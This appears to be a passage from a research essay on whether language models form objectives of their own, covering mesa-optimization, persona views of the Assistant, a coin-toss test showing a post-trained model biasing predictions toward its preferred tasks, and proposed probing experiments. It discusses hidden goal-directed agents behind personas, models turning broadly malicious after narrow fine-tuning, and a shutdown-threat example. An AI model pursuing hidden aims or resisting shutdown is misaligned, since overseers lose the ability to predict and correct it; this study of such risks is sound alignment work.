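The case for treating value estimates as a precursor to a model having its own objective starts with the fact that people plan, so predicting the text they write well may require the machinery of planning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* suggested in 2019 that a system able to reason about optimization could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize. *Conditioning Predictive Models* applies this idea to language models, which have to predict people with long-term goals. By default, the model would use this machinery only for prediction, but it might later be easy for gradient descent to repurpose it.

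Having a value estimate already in place would help training find an algorithm that pursues an objective. As with the path-star graphs, training may never find an algorithm that becomes useful only when most of its parts exist. But if an estimate of a player's prospects helps to predict resignations, training can build it even if the model doesn't use it to choose moves. The model would then still need a way to generate options and a way to select the best one.

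A language model already generates plausible options, and selecting among them can be very simple. The search added to Allie and the probe that chose between candidate paragraphs both show how useful selection can be. But researchers built the selection step in both cases, so neither result shows that a network would learn to do it.

The 2019 paper uses a toy model to explain when training might favour a learned optimizer. Suppose a network has to deal with N situations that each require a different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Finding a network that can itself apply x bits in every situation costs f(x). The total for each situation is then

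(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and f(x) is 100x, so each bit of x uses 100 bits of P. With ten situations, it is best to use all of P on ready-made habits, which gives 100 bits per situation. With 1,000 situations, habits would get only one bit per situation, whereas a learned optimizer could apply ten. Web text contains an enormous variety of situations, and an existing value estimate could lower f(x), so that a learned optimizer would use less of P.

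However, the formula measures success by the training objective, so in pretraining it favours a search for better predictions, like the one in von Oswald and colleagues' networks. A transformer also chooses each token using a fixed number of layers, and according to the 2019 paper, limits on computation time should favour ready-made rules of thumb over search. The limit is looser for models that write out their reasoning, because they can store intermediate results in the text.

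*Conditioning Predictive Models* expects capable predictors to do some optimization regardless. A model can't simulate the whole world to predict one web page, so it has to choose which details to use its limited computation on. The authors think this makes the model a mesa-optimizer "in some capacity", with accurate prediction as its goal. They still see a risk that the model might search internally over algorithms and find one with harmful aims. A model whose only goal is accurate prediction would have no reason to reject that algorithm.

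### What post-training could connect

Reinforcement learning could lead a network to choose moves using its value estimate. Suppose developers take the network that predicts the player in the state Right and reward it for winning. It will soon push almost every time. The network may have learned to predict a stronger player, or it may now use its value estimate to choose moves whoever is playing. Its behaviour in the state Right would be the same in both cases.

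*Conditioning Predictive Models* calls the more reassuring possibility the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) According to this hypothesis, the trained model still predicts text, but as if its prompt always specified the kind of author whose responses earn high rewards. The paper's authors consider this plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail:

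- Training might start with a prediction of a very helpful person, then discard everything except the part that plans how to achieve the person's goals.
- A full description of the right kind of helpful person might be more complex than an agent with a simple goal that works out how to earn rewards. Training might then favour the agent.

Mixing further pretraining with the reinforcement learning should make the first outcome less likely, because the model would still have to predict everyone else. A penalty for moving too far from the original model should have a similar effect.

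In a view close to the conditioning hypothesis, Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many *personas*, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They expect training to reuse personas because personas are already a flexible way to pursue goals, and because developers mostly reward things that a helpful, knowledgeable person might say. They compare this with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

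Some experiments support this view. OpenAI's GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on some narrow kinds of bad behaviour. Researchers found that the feature that most controlled this change was also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Another group found a direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other personas, and it already existed in the corresponding base models. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find reused features more easily than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

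Both sides can cite these results as support. If the Assistant is a character, its values belong to that character, as the simulator view holds. But post-training makes the same character appear in almost every conversation, which gives its goals much of the consistency across contexts that a base model lacks. *No, really, it predicts next tokens* mostly expects fine-tuning to select an agent the model could already simulate, but concedes that an agent appearing every time could have more coherent effects.

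Marks and colleagues do not know whether the Assistant accounts for all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour. They describe a range of possibilities:

- In the *operating system* view, the network runs the simulation and has no goals of its own.
- In the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, an alien agent plays the Assistant for its own purposes.
- In the *router* view, a simple mechanism chooses between personas and can thereby pursue a goal that none of them has.

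If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, a router might switch personas whenever a user seems bored, even though no persona is trying to hold the user's attention. If the router chose personas by estimating how engaged the user would be, it would come close to meeting the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, with a value estimate as its scoring rule. Marks and colleagues expect a router to be much less sophisticated than the personas it selects, and its goal to be fairly predictable from the training.

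Behaviour outside conversations gives some evidence against a hidden agent. When researchers left out the usual chat formatting and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it continued the text as part of a data file, much as a base model might. This could change as reinforcement learning takes up more of training, since programs that learn games from scratch this way become goal-directed without any personas to draw on. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their persona-based account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could.

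### Predicting a coin toss

To separate these views, researchers need situations in which accurate prediction and a model's own objective would lead to different outputs. The shutdown example from *No, really, it predicts next tokens* does not clearly separate them. One reader instructed ChatGPT and GPT-4 to answer everything with a song's lyrics, then threatened to shut them down unless they replied "no". They did so about two thirds of the time. Other readers offered simpler explanations than self-preservation. The models may have treated the threat as a new instruction, or predicted that a character under threat would give in.

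Predicting a coin flip doesn't involve predicting a character. Marks and colleagues wrote user messages that offered one task if a coin landed heads and another if tails, and stopped each message just before the result. In one message, heads led to a probability problem, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks, and tails led to writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

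The researchers repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides. The post-trained model gave substantially higher probabilities to the results that led to its preferred tasks, while the base model typically stayed near 50%.

Predicting 50% for a fair coin gives an average loss of 0.69, while Claude's prediction in the example gives about 2.25, counting only the two possible results. Claude was also completing the user's message, where the Assistant's preferences should have no influence. A model with its own objective would make this kind of inaccurate prediction. The base model did not show this bias, which suggests that post-training produced it.

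Post-training may have made Claude avoid any text that leads towards harmful content, which would explain the result without a search or a value estimate. When the researchers gave it the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, again outside a conversation, it always changed the subject. Marks and colleagues describe this sort of content filter as a lightweight change that is consistent with the operating system view.

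Researchers could help rule out a filter by repeating the coin test with two harmless tasks, one of which the model strongly prefers. They could also put the coin toss in a story about an assistant with the opposite preferences. If the bias reversed, it would depend on the character in the text. If it stayed the same, the Assistant's preferences would either be affecting predictions about other characters or come from something outside the personas.

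### Testing what a value feature controls

The coin test measures only behaviour, so connecting the bias with a value estimate requires an intervention. So far, steering along the functional welfare and value axes has mostly changed how a model sounds, and steering along the boundary axis had only a small effect on choices.

A clearer test would give a model a reason to find a new route to an outcome. Suppose a network predicts a character who can walk to either of two towns, and researchers raise the network's estimate of how good reaching the northern town would be. The character should turn north if the feature guides choices, but should keep to the original destination with less hesitation if the feature represents only confidence. Researchers could then block the usual road to see whether the network can find a detour, which a feature that merely made the word "north" more likely would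 not produce.

Even a successful detour would not show whether the value belonged to the character or the model. Testing characters who want opposite outcomes could help settle this. In a negotiation over a house, for example, an offer that rises from $300,000 to $320,000 is good for the seller and bad for the buyer. Researchers could record a value feature just before each of them speaks. If the feature represents the speaker's prospects, the higher offer should make it rise before the seller's lines and fall before the buyer's. If it represents an outcome that the model favours, it should change in the same way before both characters' lines.

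A value probe's results would depend on its labels. Linear probes for Othello needed the labels "mine" and "yours", and a value probe might likewise need labels relative to the speaker. Because a network could also have a separate feature for each character, or a feature for the general mood of the scene, researchers would need to steer the feature as well. Lowering it before the buyer speaks should make the buyer more pessimistic without changing what the seller wants.

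Speaker-dependent features would be good evidence that the value estimate serves prediction, but the network could still have an additional objective elsewhere. A search that finds no hidden objective would not rule one out either.

Researchers could also combine value steering and coin tosses in a single experiment. They would raise the value estimate for one of two harmless tasks, then measure the probability that the model gives to the side of the coin that leads to that task. If the estimate only signals confidence, the prediction should stay at 50%. If the probability rose, and also rose when dice or a shuffled deck replaced the coin, the value estimate would be biasing the model's predictions towards an outcome. Running the experiment on a base model and on each later stage of training would show when this bias first appears.
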